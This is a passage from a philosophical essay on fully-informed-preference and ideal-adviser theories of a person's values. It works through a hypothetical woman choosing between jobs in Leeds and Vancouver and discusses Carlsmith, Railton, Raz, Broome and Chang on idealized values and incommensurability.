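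Sobel adds that going through every relevant experience might drive the adviser mad. An adviser used to perfection might also conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. L. A. Paul argued that people deciding whether to become parents lack the experience they need to choose, but Sobel's adviser has had all the relevant experience and still can't choose.

Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. According to the review by Norlin (1995), Rosati contrasts choosing an ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. People who choose the obtuse life suppress the sensibilities they would need to appreciate the other one. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that no personality remained to prefer either. Rosati also doubts that people would have reason to listen to such an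 adviser. A tactless man's adviser must have enough empathy to know how his remarks hurt his friends, but the man may have no empathy and so no interest in what the adviser wants for him.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible, and that the arguments affect only theories that require complete information. A theory could appeal to what Maya would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that people's ideals about who to become are already among their motives, so an adviser who starts from those motives need not ignore those ideals. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, describes two further replies. Stephen Campbell would compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton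 Tupa argues that an adviser can judge a life without taking up its viewpoint, because knowing what something is like isn't the same as evaluating it.

These replies reduce the problem for Maya, who has two lives to compare rather than thousands. One mind could probably hold both. But Tupa's point is also a reason to doubt that more experience would settle the matter. If knowing exactly how it feels to miss a year of Sundays isn't an evaluation, the adviser still has to decide how much missing them matters. Her answer may depend on whether she judges as the woman who left or as the woman who stayed.

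Crazy88 and the co-author replace the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of Maya, starting from different ages and following different paths, and these versions would vote and trade. Nobody would have to live two lives or lose any memories. But someone would have to decide which versions get seats and how many votes each has, which is the same problem as deciding how much weight to give her past and future selves.

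### Who chooses the procedure

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on her. If becoming fully informed means reading everything, including this novel, then her fully informed self is an egoist. She now thinks of the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her something true about life. Other people can reject the conversion of Bob the conspiracy theorist because he ended up with false beliefs, but they can't reject hers on those grounds, because the novel would not give her any.

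One possible test is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content, as a hypnotist's might. The novel could pass this test, since it may persuade people because of what is in it. But Carlsmith points out that ordinary attachments to a home town or a family might fail, since people who grew up in a different town or family would have become attached to that one instead. For example, Maya would presumably have loved a different father if he had been the one who took her to see a bridge.

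So anyone who defines a person's values by an ideal procedure has to explain why that procedure is the right one. They can't say it gives the most accurate results, because on this view there is no fact about the person's values until the procedure produces one. Carlsmith considers three other justifications.

They might look for a procedure that is right regardless of the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, since it removes mistakes such as caring about the happiness of a puppy that is really an unconscious robot. But if the facts Maya has now don't tell her how to weigh her father against her work, it is unclear why all the facts would. The order in which she learned them could also change what she ended up valuing. Railton hoped that the advice would be fairly definite, but conceded that one of his reasons depends on order not mattering, which he called a big "if".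 Adding calm or empathy only brings in more values, because nothing about the world requires people to trust calm judgments over passionate ones.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) makes a similar objection to corrected preferences in economics. Deciding what counts as full information requires a judgment about what matters, and the preferences themselves don't provide that judgment.

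Full information would also require an enormous mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with machines that bounce light around in patterns it can't explain to the ordinary Carlsmith, who would prefer a field of happy puppies. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether the larger mind has discovered something precious or has just become alien.

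Another justification is that the person endorses the procedure now. But people may be as torn about procedures as about careers. Someone who enjoys a colleague's failures and wishes she didn't has two conflicting desires, and as with Frankfurt's higher-order desires, it isn't obvious why the wish should take priority. This justification also implies that people can't be mistaken about procedures, even a man who wants to fix his opinions at twenty and never learn anything that might disturb them.

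The last is that the person would endorse the procedure once improved. This is circular unless something else determines what counts as improvement. Requiring only that a procedure produce people who approve of it isn't enough, because successful brainwashing does that too. Someone could add checks, such as having ten copies of Maya spend a thousand years reviewing each step, but it is hard to say why the checks should stop there rather than continue with a hundred copies reviewing the first ten.

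### Two fair procedures for Maya

Maya could run into this problem with an ordinary human mind. Suppose she takes a month off and tries two exercises, using the same accurate facts in both.

In an exercise like Brandt's, she repeatedly confronts each of her existing wants with the facts. Her wish to outdo a former classmate and her dread of the airport fade within a week, but her interest in larger bridges survives. Her wish to stay grows when she pictures the 150 or so Sundays she would miss during three years abroad, and how much slower her father's speech will probably be by the end. She rates Leeds at 7 out of 10 and Vancouver at 5.

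In an exercise like Lewis's, Maya imagines each life as fully as she can, from the viewpoint of the woman who would live it. The woman in Leeds is content but sometimes restless. The woman in Vancouver cares more about her work than Maya does now, phones her father every Sunday and misses him less than Maya expected. After imagining both, Maya wants to want what the woman in Vancouver wants. She rates Vancouver at 9 and Leeds at 7.

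Neither exercise misled Maya, and both revealed her petty motive. Brandt's tests the concerns she has now, while this use of Lewis's allows for the concerns she would have in an imagined life. Preferring one exercise means deciding whether it would be a discovery or a loss if her father's absence came to bother her less. Railton's adviser would have to decide this too, because the facts about Maya that count for him include her capacity to acquire new tastes.

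She could choose whichever exercise she trusts more, but she might trust imagination at her desk and her present concerns at dinner. A defender of the latent-value view can insist that one exercise misleads her, but to show which one, they would need evidence about her hidden ranking that doesn't come from either exercise.

### Small steps, rough edges and advice

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested improving people in small steps, each approved by the earlier self. Maya might first get some sleep, then read her father's medical letters, then talk to engineers who emigrated. At every stage she would agree that the next step will leave her better placed to decide, including about what to do after that. The method is sensible, and it protects the altruist from the novel, since she would refuse to open it. But Huckleberry Finn, who believed he ought to turn Jim in, might have refused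 an abolitionist's pamphlet for the same reason. Small steps can also add up to drift, as Ullmann-Margalit's reversible trials could. The commenter acknowledged that the method is much less useful once it has dealt with the most obvious problems.

It may also be enough for most procedures to agree on most things. Some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person may have. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his plausible improved selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. A comment under *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, neither life is better for that person. Both of Maya's exercises put no weight on beating her classmate, and both would presumably rule out leaving her father without proper care. This reply seems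 right, and it settles many questions about what a person values, but not whether Maya should accept the job.

Others treat a person's improved selves as advisers and give up the idea that these selves *define* the person's values. For crazy88 and a co-author, the parliament is a way for an AI to learn what someone values accurately enough to act well, so it need not work in every conceivable case. This makes the objections less damaging, but it assumes that there is something for the parliament to be accurate about, and they don't say what that is.

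Carlsmith gives up that assumption too. He would consult his improved selves as he might consult wise friends, and decide for himself how far to defer to them. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject such a self. On this view people partly create their values by choosing, which makes it hard to see how such a choice could be mistaken, or how it would differ from flipping a coin. Carlsmith admits he hasn't worked out an answer, though he notes that people making these choices, unlike most people flipping a coin, are not indifferent.

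### What full information may leave open

The main doubt remaining after Ruth Chang's small-improvement argument is that one city might rank higher for Maya without her knowing it. We can suppose, then, that Maya is fully informed and faces the same choice. She prefers Vancouver with an extra £2,000 a year to Vancouver without it, but she still doesn't prefer either version to Leeds, and she wouldn't be indifferent about swapping. Ignorance of ordinary facts can't explain this. Someone who believes in a hidden ranking could say that she is missing a fact about which life is better, but there can be no such fact under a theory that defines her values by her informed verdict.

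This also affects Railton, who allows that an improved self might find several options equally appealing and calls them equal-best. If they were equal, the £2,000 would break the tie. Philosophers disagree about how else to describe such options.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not of equal value. He took the mark of this relation to be that one option can be slightly improved without becoming better than the other. In his view, a person's reasons may not settle which option to choose, and then either choice is reasonable. He also thought that some values partly consist in a refusal to compare, so that people who would put a price on a friend's companionship don't understand friendship. By that standard, if any of Maya's £25,000 was meant to be the price of her Sundays with her father, her mistake was to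 price them at all, whatever the figure.

John Broome argued in the 1990s that such cases are better understood as vagueness. Imagine a long row of offers from Vancouver, each paying £1 a year more than the last. Leeds beats the offers at the bottom, and the offers at the top beat Leeds. In between is a zone where neither seems better. Broome's argument about this zone runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that in the middle of the zone it is plainly false that Leeds is better and plainly false that Vancouver is better, as Raz thinks.
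2. It is hard to believe that a single pound marks the exact point where Leeds stops being better. So near the bottom of the zone there should be offers for which it is unclear whether Leeds is better, but still plainly false that Vancouver is.
3. For those offers, Leeds has something in its favor that Vancouver lacks. Broome thinks this is enough to make Leeds better.
4. But then it isn't unclear whether Leeds is better, which contradicts step 2.
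5. So either the zone has perfectly sharp edges, or step 1 is wrong and the whole zone is vague.

Broome concludes that inside the zone it is vague which option is better, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Critics such as Erik Carlson reject step 3, which is the weakest step because an option with an unclear claim to be better may not actually be better. Anyone who can believe in the sharp edge will also find Raz's view easier to accept.

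Chang's alternative is that the two lives are on a par. They differ in ways that matter, but neither difference outweighs the other. Most reasons come from facts, such as the salary or her father's illness, and Maya can't change their weight by deciding to. Chang's most distinctive claim is that when those reasons don't settle the choice, Maya can create another by committing herself to an option. If she commits to being an engineer who builds large bridges, that commitment gives her a new reason to go.

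Some philosophers doubt that anyone can create a reason by an act of will, since Maya could cancel it as easily as she made it. Chang can answer that promises and friendships also begin with something people do, and still bind them afterwards. That comparison helps only partly, because a promise is usually made to another person who can object if it is broken, while Maya's commitment might last only as long as she keeps it up. Raz's view doesn't require this power, since he thinks people can reasonably choose between such options without any further reason.

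If Chang is right, any ideal adviser can tell Maya only so much. Suppose the assistant simulates a fully informed Maya, who finds the two lives on a par and then commits to Vancouver. That commitment gives the simulated Maya a reason to go, but not the real one. If the assistant ran the simulation again with a slightly different morning, the simulated Maya might commit to Leeds. The assistant would have learned that both lives are open to Maya, but she hasn't made the commitment herself, and nobody can make it for her by working out what she would do.
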